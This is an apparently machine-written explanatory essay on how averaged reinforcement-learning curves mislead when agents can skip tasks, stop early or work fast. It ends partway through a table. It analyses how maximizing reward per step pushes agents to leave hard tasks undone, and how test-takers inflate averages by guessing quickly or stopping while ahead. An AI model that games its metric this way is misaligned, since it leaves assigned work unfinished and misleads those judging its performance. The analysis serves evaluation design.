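# How averaged learning curves mislead when agents can skip steps or ignore tasks

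## How an agent's learning curve is made

A learning curve is a graph of performance against experience. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The vertical axis of its learning curve usually shows an average of the reward the program collects, and the horizontal axis shows some measure of how long the program has trained. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) notes that this plot is standard in the field. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a paper on testing programs that play Atari video games, says researchers can use it to judge how quickly a program learns, how well it does at its best, how stable its solutions are, and whether more data would probably improve it.

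An averaged learning curve can rise, dip or flatten even when the program has become neither better nor worse at its tasks. This can happen when the program is able to skip a task, stop early, leave out steps or take a longer route, because these choices change how long an attempt lasts and which attempts enter the average.

### Agents, episodes and returns

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook (2018) describes this setup in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and selects an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. A step has no fixed duration, and its action can be anything from changing the voltage in a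 robot's motor to making a high-level decision. For an agent built on a language model, a step is one turn or one tool call. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts tool calls, terminal operations and code execution as actions.

Rewards define the agent's goal. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a robot in a maze gets −1 for every step until it escapes, which favours a quick escape. In another, a robot that collects empty cans gets zero most of the time and +1 for each can.

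An episode is a sequence of steps from a starting state to an end, such as one game or one trip through the maze, after which the environment resets. It is usually one attempt at one task. A task is a single problem set to the agent, which the agent may solve, fail or skip. An agent skips a task when it leaves without a real attempt, using few or no steps. In *AgentJet*, a system for training language model agents, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise define an episode as the complete execution of a task, and note that an agent may go through many turns before it receives any reward. Episodes vary in length, partly because of the agent's own actions. Many environments also have a time limit, which ends an unfinished episode after a set number of steps.

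The rewards of an episode add up to its return. For an episode of $T$ steps,

$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T.$$

Many programs discount this sum. They multiply each reward by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below one, once for every step before it arrives, so later rewards count for less.

Training alternates between collecting experience and updating the agent, and each round is called an iteration. In a typical round documented by Ray, the project behind the training library RLlib, the program collects samples in parallel, joins them into one batch, uses it to update the model and returns the metrics gathered along the way. Those metrics usually supply one point on the learning curve. A run is one complete training of one agent from one random seed, the number that sets the program's random choices. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare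 an agent to a rat in a laboratory maze and the algorithm that produces it to the rat's subspecies, because individuals of the same subspecies can still perform quite differently. A checkpoint is a copy of the agent saved at one moment of training, which evaluators can test without further learning.

### From a log to a point

Take the can-collecting robot again, and let its task in each room be to pick up every can. In one iteration it visits three rooms. (The numbers are invented.)

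| Episode | Cans in the room | Cans collected (return) | Steps | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 20 | yes |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 | no |

The log records 9 units of reward, 30 steps and 3 episodes. To turn it into a point on a graph, the programmer has to choose what to sum, what to divide by, which episodes and runs to pool, and what to count along the horizontal axis.

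The sum and the divisor together fix what the point measures. Write $N$ for the number of episodes, $G_i$ and $T_i$ for the return and length of episode $i$, and $M$ for the number of tasks assigned to the agent. Let $s_j$ be 1 if the agent solves task $j$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{return per episode} = \frac{\sum_i G_i}{N} = \frac{2+6+1}{3} = 3$$

$$\text{reward per step} = \frac{\sum_i G_i}{\sum_i T_i} = \frac{9}{4+20+6} = 0.3$$

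$$\text{completion rate} = \frac{\sum_j s_j}{M} = \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.67$$

Return per episode equals reward per step times mean episode length, so 0.3 per step over an average of 10 steps gives 3. It can therefore change because the agent earns reward at a different rate or because its episodes become longer or shorter. Completion rate doesn't depend on episode length, and it is divided by the number of assigned tasks, including any missing from the log. Suppose the robot had also been assigned a fourth room and skipped it, and the program had opened no episode for it. Return per episode and reward per step would stay at 3 and 0.3, but the completion rate would fall to 2/4. The attempt rate, which is the share of assigned tasks that the agent tries to solve, would be 3/4.

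A graph's label often doesn't make clear what the total reward was divided by. In a PyTorch tutorial on training an agent to balance a pendulum, "average reward" is the mean over all steps in a batch. In MathWorks' training software for MATLAB, "AverageReward" is a mean over a window of episodes. The robot's iteration would appear as 0.3 in the PyTorch plot and as 3 in the MATLAB one, and the caption "average reward per iteration" would fit both. The ALF library offers an "AverageReturn" per episode and an "AverageReward" per time step, but it calculates the per-step reward within each episode before averaging across episodes. For the robot, that gives 2/4, 6/20 and 1/6, with a mean of about 0.32 rather than 0.30, because the four-step episode counts as much as the twenty-step one.

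These differences can be large. Over the ten iterations that the PyTorch tutorial prints, the average reward per step rises from 9.10 to 9.26, less than 2 percent, while the longest episode in a batch grows from 12 steps to 61. At roughly nine points a step, the return of that longest episode must have risen from a little over 100 to more than 500. Someone who looked only at the per-step average could easily think that training had hardly begun to work.

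The *Training Metrics* documentation for RLinf, another training library, covers success rate, episode return and reward normalized by episode length. Its developers recommend success rate for robots and other embodied agents, and call the length-normalized reward "hard to read as real performance". They also have reservations about return when the only reward comes at the end, because it stays near zero until the agent starts to succeed.

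*Evaluating RL Algorithms*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, notes that plots of accumulated reward commonly show the undiscounted total, although the algorithms optimize a discounted one.

### Pooling and the horizontal axis

A single iteration may contain few episodes, so programs often pool several iterations. The library Stable-Baselines3 averages training reward over 100 episodes by default, so one point can mix the behaviour of several successive versions of the agent. Episodes still in progress have no final return, so they can't be included in the average. Answers on Ray's user forum differ on what RLlib reports if no episode finishes during an iteration. According to *Meaning of episode_reward_mean*, the metric is empty, while according to *Constant episode_reward_mean over training, even setting horizon parameter*, it keeps its old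 value. In the latter case, the curve is flat because there is no new data, and the agent may still be changing a great deal.

An agent in training usually takes some random actions to explore, and these lower its reward. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024), which reviewed how a selection of key publications present their learning curves, found that some plot the reward collected during training, but the prevalent practice is to pause training, switch off exploration and average the return over test episodes. Patterson and colleagues regard these as fundamentally different measurements. Training returns measure how much the agent earns while it learns, and test returns estimate how well it would do if it stopped learning at that point. The right one to plot depends on whether the agent will have to keep learning while in use. Researchers then commonly average the curves of several runs, and sometimes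 of several tasks, into one line.

The horizontal axis may count steps, episodes, iterations or model updates, and Atari researchers often count video frames. The choice changes the curve's shape even when the learning is identical. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) shows this for an idealized learner. With a constant learning rate, each update removes the same fraction of the remaining error, so the curve is exponential when plotted against updates. But the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of real interactions with the environment, so halving it takes four times as many interactions. A steep early climb followed by a long tail may therefore be partly due to the units on the axis. The choice between steps and episodes also determines how much experience each agent gets before a comparison.

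*Open RL Benchmark* found no uniformity in any aspect of the learning curves it examined. The publications almost never explained their choices, and some did not state what those choices were. A few older papers did not specify what the vertical axis measured.

### One agent in a maze

Patterson and colleagues print a curve from a single run, without averaging across agents. Their agent trains for 30,000 steps with the Expected Sarsa learning algorithm in a small maze with a fixed starting point. It receives +1 on reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and zero at every other step. The discount factor is 0.99, so an episode of $T$ steps has a return of about $0.99^T$. (Their formal definition uses the exponent $T-1$, which would raise every value by one percent.) The best route takes 15 steps, for a return of 0.86.

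The horizontal axis counts steps, and the curve's height at each step is the return of the whole episode containing that step. The curve is therefore a staircase, with wider stairs for longer episodes.

The first stair lies just below 0.2. Since $0.99^{160}$ is about 0.2, the agent must have found the goal after slightly more than 160 steps. Patterson and colleagues attribute this to chance, and no other explanation seems likely, because the agent had not yet received any reward to guide it. The height of that stair is therefore not evidence of learning.

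Next the curve drops to zero and stays there for the length of one very long episode. The agent reached the goal in that episode and received the full +1, but so late that discounting reduced it to almost nothing. Any episode of more than about 460 steps has a return below 0.01. According to *Evaluating RL Algorithms*, a flat line in a plot of average reward shows that the algorithm has stopped learning. On that reading, the maze agent lost its early skill and then learned nothing for a while. But the width of the flat part shows little beyond the length of the episode. The flat part can't show whether the agent was improving in the meantime, because all its steps have the same value, which depends on when the episode ends.

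A slow start of this kind may not affect later learning much. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), navigation agents had 200 steps per episode to find a target. They failed at first for a period whose length varied at random and did not affect how they learned afterwards, so the researchers shifted each agent's curve to start when its average episode first dropped below 180 steps. The parallel with the maze agent is loose, because these agents failed over many short episodes while the maze agent spent its flat period inside a single long one. In both cases, though, the wait before regular success depends partly on luck.

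In the last part of the maze curve, the return stays between 0.84 (17 steps) and 0.86 (15 steps). This is good evidence of learning, because the agent repeatedly takes a nearly shortest route, which chance would not produce. The plateau does not show whether a second run would go as well, or whether the agent reached this level quickly, which can only be judged by comparison with another agent.

Every finished episode in this maze ends at the goal, so the completion rate over finished episodes is 100 percent from the first lucky success onwards. The entire climb from zero to 0.86 is a gain in speed, which a plot of completion rate would not show.

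The result also depends on whether the average is taken over steps or episodes. Patterson and colleagues average the curve over all its steps and get 0.827. If the plateau is about 0.85, the shortfall is equivalent to roughly 800 steps at zero. Averaging over episodes would almost erase this shortfall, because the long episode would be only one of about 1,800.

The maze curve is easy to interpret because it shows one run on one task with a known shortest route, so a reader can convert every height on it back into a number of steps. In other experiments, several causes can affect the curve at once. In *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Navigation in Unknown Curved Tubular Conduit* (2025), a simulated drone learned to fly through tubes of increasing difficulty. Its average return had been between 200 and 250 but settled near 150 at the hardest level, although its success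 rate was comparable. The researchers attribute the drop partly to the tubes' tight bends, which led to shorter episodes and less reward per step even on successful flights, and partly to the small number of training updates the agent received at that level. A reader cannot separate these two causes using average return alone. Any rise, dip or plateau in a learning curve may likewise reflect how episodes are built and counted as well as what the agent has learned.

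## Reward per step falls when the agent solves longer tasks

An agent that learns to solve long tasks it used to skip completes more tasks, but its reward per step can fall. Long tasks take up most of its steps, so the average drops if they yield less reward per step than the agent earned before.

### Where the average settles

Suppose an agent works through a long stream of tasks, one straight after another. Write $G$ for the reward it collects on one task and $T$ for the number of steps it spends there. As the stream gets longer,

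$$\frac{\text{total reward}}{\text{total steps}} \to \frac{E[G]}{E[T]},$$

where $E$ stands for the expected value, the mean over the whole mix of tasks. This is the renewal-reward theorem. Vlasiou (2014), in *Renewal Processes with Costs and Rewards*, uses the example of a taxi, where each ride has a length and a fare that depends on it. In the long run the taxi's earnings per hour equal the mean fare divided by the mean length of a ride in hours.

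The core of the proof is short. Let $N(t)$ be the number of tasks the agent has finished by step $t$, and $R(t)$ the reward from them. Then

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} = \frac{R(t)}{N(t)} \times \frac{N(t)}{t}.$$

The fraction $R(t)/N(t)$ is the average reward per finished task, and by the law of large numbers it approaches $E[G]$. The fraction $N(t)/t$ approaches $1/E[T]$, since an agent that averages five steps per task finishes one task every five steps.

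The theorem assumes that the pairs $(G, T)$ are independent across tasks, come from the same distribution, and have finite means. Within a task, reward and length may depend on each other in any way. The first task may follow a different distribution, because its influence fades. Reward may also arrive in pieces during a task, as long as the rewards stay within fixed limits. Vlasiou constructs a counterexample without such limits. In each cycle the reward builds up and returns to zero, but it varies so much in between that the average has no expected value until the cycle ends.

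Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proves the same relation for reinforcement learning episodes. The proof requires that every episode start in the same way, regardless of how the last one ended, and that the average episode length be finite however the agent behaves. A time limit guarantees finite length, but a pole-balancing task without one fails the second condition because a perfect agent would never drop the pole.

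Huang also points out that average episode length can change by orders of magnitude during training. It grows in pole balancing and shrinks in Mountain-Car, where a car has to get out of a valley. In an experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, episode length grew sevenfold. By the theorem, the growth factor of return per episode must then have been seven times that of reward per step.

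Training breaks one of the assumptions because the agent keeps changing, so its tasks don't all come from one distribution of rewards and lengths. The limit $E[G]/E[T]$ is the reward per step that one version of the agent would approach if it stopped learning and kept working. A point on the learning curve is close to this value if the iteration contains enough tasks and the agent changes little during it.

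### Easy tasks and hard tasks

In this constructed example, half the tasks are easy and take 1 step to solve, and half are hard and take 9. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each task it solves. It can skip any task, which takes 1 step and earns no reward. Rewards are not discounted, and there is no penalty per step. The arithmetic is simplest for pairs of one easy and one hard task.

| What the agent does | Reward per pair | Steps per pair | Reward per step | Completion rate |
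|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips everything | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Solves easy tasks, skips hard ones | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Solves everything | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 100% |
| Solves everything, hard tasks in 5 steps | 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 100% |

The curve climbs to 0.5, drops to 0.2 and recovers to 0.33. If the shortest possible solution takes five steps, the curve flattens at 0.33, a third below its peak. The agent never loses a skill, but anyone who saw only this curve would probably conclude that it had forgotten something and then relearned part of it. A programmer who kept the checkpoint with the highest reward per step would get an agent that leaves every hard task undone.

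A plot of cumulative reward has no dip in this example, but it can lead to the same mistake. *Evaluating RL Algorithms* recommends judging the final policy by the slope of that plot once learning has stabilized. Here the slope is 0.5 for an earlier stretch and 0.33 at the end, so by this test the final policy is worse than the earlier one, which skipped half its work.

The fall from 0.5 to 0.2 need not be sudden. Let $p$ be the share of hard tasks that the agent attempts, and suppose for now that every attempt succeeds. The easy task in each pair pays 1 and takes 1 step. The hard task pays $p$ on average and takes $9p + (1-p) = 1 + 8p$ steps. Therefore

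$$\text{reward per step} = \frac{1+p}{2+8p}.$$

| Share of hard tasks attempted ($p$) | Reward per step | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 55% |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 100% |

Most of the drop comes early. The slope of the formula is $-6/(2+8p)^2$, which is $-1.5$ at the start and only $-0.06$ at the end. More than a third of the drop happens while the agent takes on its first tenth of the hard tasks. Between $p = 0.5$ and $p = 1$, the agent learns half of all the hard tasks and its completion rate climbs from 75 to 100 percent, but the curve falls by only 0.05. If each iteration contains 100 randomly drawn tasks, the standard error of a point in this range is about 0.02 to 0.03, so the decline could easily look like a plateau.

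Real agents usually fail at hard tasks before they succeed, which makes the dip deeper. Suppose the agent attempts every hard task, spends 9 steps on each and succeeds with probability $q$. Its reward per step is then $(1+q)/10$. The curve drops from 0.5 to 0.1 when the agent starts attempting hard tasks and fails them all, then rises to 0.2 once every attempt succeeds. Some of the dip does reflect bad performance, since the agent spends steps on failed attempts, but reward per step stays well below 0.5 even when the agent never fails.

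The dip also depends on the order in which the agent learns the tasks. If it learns the hard tasks first and skips the easy ones, it earns 1 per 10 steps, or 0.1. Once it also learns the easy tasks, it earns 0.2. Its reward per step only rises, from 0 to 0.2, but the final agent is identical to the one whose reward per step fell from 0.5 to 0.2.

### When a new skill lowers the average

The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let $G$ and $T$ now stand for the agent's current mean reward and mean steps per task, and suppose a new skill adds $\Delta G$ to the reward and $\Delta T$ to the steps, with $\Delta T$ above zero. Cross-multiplying shows that

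$$\frac{G + \Delta G}{T + \Delta T} < \frac{G}{T} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \frac{\Delta G}{\Delta T} < \frac{G}{T}.$$

Learning a new task lowers the average when the extra reward per extra step, compared with what the agent did before, is below the current average. Skipping a hard task already takes 1 step, so solving it in nine steps adds 8 steps. The extra reward per extra step is then 1/8, below the current average of 0.5. With the five-step solution it is 1/4, which is still too low. For the agent that solves everything to match the old peak, the hard solution would have to shrink to 3 steps, because $2/(1+3) = 0.5$, or a nine-step task would have to give a reward of 4.

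The equations for optimal behaviour under an average-reward objective contain the same comparison. Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, study problems in which actions take different lengths of time. In their optimality equation, the value of an action is its expected reward, minus its expected duration times the optimal reward rate, plus the value of what follows. The subtracted term is the reward the agent could otherwise have earned in that time. If the optimal rate is 0.5 per step, the 8 extra steps on a hard task bring in 1 but take time in which the agent could have earned 4.

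The same new skill can raise or lower reward per step, depending on what else the agent can do. An agent that earns nothing loses no reward by spending time on a task, so any first success raises its average. As it gets better at quick tasks, its average rises, and the next skill it learns becomes more likely to lower it. If the easy tasks took 10 steps instead of 1, an agent that solved them and skipped the hard ones would earn 1/11, or about 0.09 per step. Learning the nine-step tasks would then raise this to 2/19, or about 0.11.

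Ecologists use a closely related rule for animals that come across prey. According to *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, experiments show that animals make such choices optimally or very nearly so, accepting a pursuit when its reward rate exceeds the background rate. Whether an artificial agent should skip hard tasks for the same reason depends on what its designers want from it.

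### Averaging each episode's own rate

If a program computes reward per step for each episode and then averages the results, as the ALF library does, the average rises instead of falling from 0.5 to 0.2. The agent that solves everything earns 1 per step on an easy task and 1/9 per step on a hard one, for a mean of 5/9, or about 0.56.

| What the agent does | Total reward / total steps | Mean of each episode's own rate |
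|---|---|---|
| Skips everything | 0 | 0 |
| Solves easy tasks, skips hard ones | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Solves everything | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Solves everything, hard tasks in 5 steps | 0.33 | 0.6 |

When the agent goes from solving half the tasks to solving all of them, its score on the same data falls by 60 percent under one average and rises by 11 percent under the other.

The two averages differ in how they weight the episodes. Total reward over total steps is also an average of the episodes' own rates, but each episode counts in proportion to its length. When the agent solves everything, hard tasks take up nine steps in every ten. Their rate of 1/9 therefore gets a weight of 0.9, the easy tasks' rate of 1 gets a weight of 0.1, and the sum is 0.2. The other average gives each episode the same weight. With a bar for the mean over episodes, the gap is

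$$\frac{\overline{G}}{\overline{T}} - \overline{\left(\frac{G}{T}\right)} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(T,\, G/T)}{\overline{T}}.$$

Longer episodes have lower rates here, so the covariance on the right is negative, and the formula gives $0.2 - 0.56 = -0.36$. If rate and length are uncorrelated, the two averages are equal.

Long episodes dominate more than it may seem. Vlasiou uses the renewal-reward theorem to derive the inspection paradox, which says that the cycle in progress at a random moment has an average length of $E[T^2]/E[T]$, where $T$ is the length of a cycle. This is longer than the mean length unless all cycles are equally long. For the agent that solves everything, the mean episode lasts 5 steps, but the episode containing a randomly chosen step lasts 8.2 steps on average.

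An example with speeds shows why only one of these averages measures throughput. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) describes a traveller who covers the same distance twice, first at 20 km/h and then at 40. The average speed is the harmonic mean, about 26.7 km/h, rather than the arithmetic mean of 30, because the slow leg takes twice as long. In the task example, each solved task corresponds to a fixed distance. The harmonic mean of 1 and 1/9 is $2/(1+9) = 0.2$, the same as total reward over total steps. Once the agent skips anything, the harmonic mean no longer works, because a skip has a rate of zero and zero has no reciprocal, but total reward can still be divided by total steps.

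Studies of animal behaviour have separate names for the two quantities. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* calls the long-term rate the "ratio of expectations" and the average of per-trial rates the "expectation of ratios". Foraging theory often assumes that animals maximize the long-term rate, because doing so is consistent with minimizing lost opportunities elsewhere, as Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) explain in *Rate currencies and the foraging starling*. According to the mouse study, the average of per-trial rates is not optimal in theory but may be closer to what animals actually maximize. The study uses a modified version of this average as its model of a rational mouse.

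The average of per-episode rates can thus be a reasonable description of behaviour, but it doesn't predict total reward. At 0.56 per step, an agent would earn about 560 in 1,000 steps, but the agent that solves everything completes 200 tasks in that time and earns 200. The average is also a poor substitute for the completion rate. It moves in the right direction here, but it rises by only 0.06 when the agent learns half of all its tasks.

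### The case for reward per step

Reward per step is still the right objective when the work never ends and reward depends on throughput.

In such work there may be no episodes at all, so return per episode has no meaning, and the total reward over an endless future is usually infinite. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, therefore treat the average reward per step as a viable way to evaluate an agent on a continuing problem, which is a problem with no natural breaks. They define it as

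$$r(\pi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} E[R_t],$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Immediate and distant rewards count equally. In one of their small examples, an agent goes round a loop of three states and receives 3 on one of the three moves, so its average reward is 1 wherever it starts.

*Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) lists scheduling, queueing, resource allocation and communication networks among the fields that use the average-reward objective. Naik and colleagues plot learning curves of reward per step for a queueing problem. Customers of different priority ask for a limited number of servers, and the agent accepts or rejects each one. The share of customers served would be a poor score for this agent, because doing the job well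 includes turning away low-paying customers to keep servers free for better ones.

The choice of objective also changes what agents learn. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained simulated robots to move forward as fast as possible. When a robot was about to fall or had flipped over, the environment returned it to the start and gave it a penalty of 10. Some agents trained on the continuing version of the task, where rewards after a reset still count, and others on the episodic version, where only rewards up to the reset count. The researchers then ran both kinds of agent for 10,000 steps in the continuing version.

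One clear contrast came from Humanoid, a simulated human figure, trained with an algorithm called SAC. The agent from the continuing version earned a reward of 8.01 per step and needed 163.5 resets on average, while the agent from the episodic version earned 6.16 and needed 1.4. The penalties for the resets come to only about 0.16 per step, far less than the gain in reward. Return per episode would reverse the ranking, because the continuing agent is reset roughly every 61 steps and collects only about 490 between resets, while the episodic agent goes about 7,000 steps and collects about 44,000. The figures for the episodic agent are rough estimates because it needed so few resets.

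The pattern has exceptions. Across 20 pairings of five robots with four algorithms, training on the continuing version gave the higher reward per step in 16, though not always by a statistically significant margin, and more resets in 13. A high reward rate also didn't always require frequent resets. When the researchers raised the penalty from 1 to 100, the SAC Humanoid's resets dropped from 215.3 to 2.2, while its reward per step before penalties stayed at about 7.6.

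Reward per step measures throughput only if all steps take about the same time, but a language model agent's tool call might last a second or an hour. Yu and colleagues account for this by dividing total reward by elapsed time instead of by the number of actions. The rule for when a new skill lowers the average still applies, with time in place of steps.

Whether the drop from 0.5 to 0.2 is a real loss therefore depends on whether steps or tasks are scarce. Given 1,000 steps and an endless queue of tasks, the agent that skips the hard ones earns 500, and the agent that solves everything earns 200. An owner paid by throughput loses income, even though the agent has become more capable. Given a list of 1,000 tasks that must all be done, the agent that skips finishes in 1,000 steps but leaves 500 tasks unsolved, while the other agent solves them all in 5,000 steps.

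## When skipping, stopping or stalling raises the score

In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent that skips every hard task earns 0.5 per step, and the agent that solves everything earns 0.2. This is a problem for training as well as for reading the curve. An algorithm that maximizes reward per step will push the agent towards skipping, because skipping is the best policy under that score.

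### When an attempt is worth its steps

Suppose the agent can either attempt or skip each task in a long stream. Write $\rho^*$ for the highest reward per step that any policy can achieve. Every policy then satisfies $E[G]/E[T] \le \rho^*$, which is the same as

$$E[G] - \rho^* E[T] \le 0,$$

and the best policy reaches zero. So the best policy is the one that maximizes reward after paying a charge of $\rho^*$ for every step. This quantity is a sum over tasks, which means the agent can decide each task separately. If an attempt earns $r$ in $t$ steps and a skip earns nothing in $c$ steps, the attempt is better when $r - \rho^* t > -\rho^* c$, or

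$$\frac{r}{t-c} > \rho^*.$$

The agent should attempt a task only if the task's extra reward per extra step exceeds the best achievable reward per step. The agent's current average reward per step determines only whether a new skill will raise or lower the curve.

In the example, a hard task gives a reward of 1 for 8 extra steps, so its ratio of reward to extra steps is 1/8. Easy tasks take no longer than a skip, so the agent should always attempt them. Let $f$ be the share of tasks that are easy. An agent that skips the hard ones spends one step on every task and earns $f$ per step. An agent that solves everything earns $1/(9-8f)$ per step. These rates are equal at $f = 1/8$, and attempting the hard tasks earns more per step only if fewer than one task in eight is easy.

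| Share of easy tasks | Reward per step, hard tasks skipped | Reward per step, everything solved | Tasks left undone by skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 75% |
| 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 1/16 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 94% |

When a quarter of the tasks are easy, the policy with the highest reward per step leaves three quarters of the work undone.

These figures assume that every attempt succeeds. If the agent solves a hard task with probability $q$, the threshold falls to $q/8$. If one task in ten is easy, a fully skilled agent should attempt the hard tasks, since 1/8 is more than 1/10, but an agent that solves only half of them should skip them, since 1/16 is less. A learner at that stage could easily stop practising the hard tasks just before practice would start to raise its score.

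The threshold also depends on how many steps a skip takes. If it takes $c$ steps instead of one, the agent does better by attempting the hard tasks when $f < c/8$. If half the tasks are easy, a skip would have to take more than 4 steps for the agent to do better by solving everything. A penalty on each skip would have the same effect, but if skips take one step, it would have to exceed 0.6, which is more than half the reward for solving a task.

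### Which prey to ignore

The ecologists' rule for prey uses the same comparison. In the standard model, the profitability of a type of prey is its energy content divided by its handling time, the time a predator needs to catch and eat it. According to *Stomach fullness shapes prey choice decisions in crab plovers (Dromas ardeola)*, prey is worth taking only if its profitability at least equals the predator's long-term average rate of energy intake.

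The task example fits this model if the first step on any task counts as search. The agent needs one step to find a task, whether or not it goes on to solve it. An easy task then has a handling time of zero and a hard one a handling time of 8, so the hard task's profitability is 1/8. *Opportunistic random searcher versus intentional search image user* gives an explicit form of the threshold. The predator always takes the better prey, A, and ignores the poorer prey, B, once the density of A exceeds a value proportional to

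$$\frac{\tau_S\, c_B}{c_A \tau_B - c_B \tau_A},$$

where $\tau_S$ is a search time, $c$ is energy and $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ are handling times. With the numbers from the example this is $1/(8-0)$, one eighth again. The formula is known as the zero-one rule because the predator takes either all of the poorer prey it meets or none.

A predator should therefore become less choosy when good prey runs out. *The Effects of a Competitor on the Foraging Behaviour*, a study of shore crabs, describes a classic laboratory test by Elner and Hughes. With unlimited mussels, the crabs chose sizes close to the predicted optimum. As the best mussels disappeared, they took progressively less valuable ones, both larger and smaller. The crabs' diet changed because they had different prey to choose from, even though their abilities stayed the same.

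The experimental support for the rule has limits. According to the crab plover study, the rule works less well when an animal can find and handle food faster than it can digest it. Charnov (1976), in *Optimal foraging*, found that a praying mantis behaved as his model predicted, but still argued that energy efficiency might be only one of several causes. An animal that chooses as the model predicts isn't necessarily maximizing its rate of intake. Similarly, an artificial agent that skips hard tasks may simply be unable to solve them.

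### The same comparison inside a learning algorithm

Some learning algorithms make this comparison directly. Shtossel and colleagues describe one called SMART, for semi-Markov decision processes, the problems with actions of varying length that Yu and colleagues study. It uses the terms of their optimality equation, but with a running estimate $\rho$ in place of the optimal reward rate. When an action earns reward $r$ and takes time $\tau$, the algorithm adjusts the action's value using

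$$r - \rho\,\tau + \text{the value of the best next action}.$$

With time measured in steps, solving a hard task contributes $1 - 9\rho$ and skipping it contributes $-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the estimated rate. What comes after the task is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the choice. At a rate of 0.1, solving is worth 0.1 and skipping is worth −0.1, so the agent should solve the task. At a rate of 0.5, solving is worth −3.5 and skipping is worth −0.5, so it should skip. Skipping becomes the better choice once the rate exceeds 1/8.

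The estimated reward rate changes during training, so the agent's preference can change too. An agent that earns little at first may learn to attempt hard tasks, then drop them as it gets better at easy ones. Its reward per step would rise while its completion rate fell. The timing would depend partly on how the algorithm estimates the reward rate. SMART divides total reward by total time so far, so its estimate will lag behind an improving agent. A later variant, Relaxed-SMART, gives more weight to recent experience, so the agent would probably drop hard tasks sooner.

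An agent that maximizes reward per step will still choose a longer task if the reward is large enough for the task's length. *Reinforcement Learning Tutorial 7, Week 8* (Andreadis and Herrmann, 2025) describes a robot that chooses between a nearby printer with an acceptable reward and a distant mail room with a good one. R-learning, an algorithm that compares each reward with a running average, quickly learns that the mail room is the better choice. Q-learning, which discounts later rewards, favors the printer if the discounting is strong.

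### Tests that last a fixed time

Skipping saves steps for other tasks. In a fixed-time test, an agent can also raise its score by working very fast or by stopping. Hernández-Orallo (2010), in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, studied this problem while looking for an intelligence test fair to agents of very different speeds.

His example is a half-hour test with a long series of exercises on one subject. A student gets a new exercise after finishing the previous one and scores 1 or 0 on each.

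| Student | Exercises done | Correct (total) | Average per exercise | Average × √(exercises per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 2/3 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 42 | 18 | 3/7 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4/5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 50 | 1/100 | 1.0 |

Ranked by total, the students' order is 4, 2, 1, 3. Ranking by average reverses it, so Student 4, who answers at random, drops from first to last, and Student 3, who is slow but gets nearly everything right, rises from last to first. Dividing the totals by time doesn't change the ranking, because every student has the same half hour.

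The last column is a compromise that Hernández-Orallo considers and rejects. (The values here are calculated from his formula and the students' counts. He gives 2.3, 2.26, 1.6 and 1, which would put student 1 narrowly first, but only the 1 fits the formula.) He rejects it because a fast enough agent can come out ahead on any score that increases with speed, however poor its answers are. A random student who got one exercise in a thousand right would need to do about eight million of them to score 4 and overtake everyone in the table, which is unrealistic for a person but not for a program.

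The plain average avoids this problem, since speed alone doesn't change it. But it opens the door to another trick. One of the students in the illustration answers at random, very quickly, until an answer is right, and then does nothing for the rest of the test. If each guess succeeds with probability $p$, the first success comes on guess $N$ and the student's average is $1/N$. Its expected value is

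$$E\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{p(1-p)^{n-1}}{n} = \frac{-p \ln p}{1-p}.$$

For $p = 1/100$ this is about 0.047, so Student 4 could have more than quadrupled the expected average by stopping after the first right answer, without knowing the subject any better.

### Stopping while ahead

To counter the advantage, Hernández-Orallo uses "balanced" environments, which penalise wrong answers as much as they reward right ones. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and an agent that acts randomly at a constant rate has an expected total of zero. Fast guessing then earns nothing on average, but an agent can still raise its expected score by stopping.

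Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) describe the trick. The agent takes one random action and stops if the reward is positive. Otherwise it keeps acting, fast and at random, until its average reward is positive, and then stops. If rewards are +1 or −1 with equal probability, the agent stops as soon as it has received one more +1 than −1. Its total is then always +1, so its average is $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ now stands for the number of actions it took.

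| Actions before stopping | Probability | Average reward | Contribution to the expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
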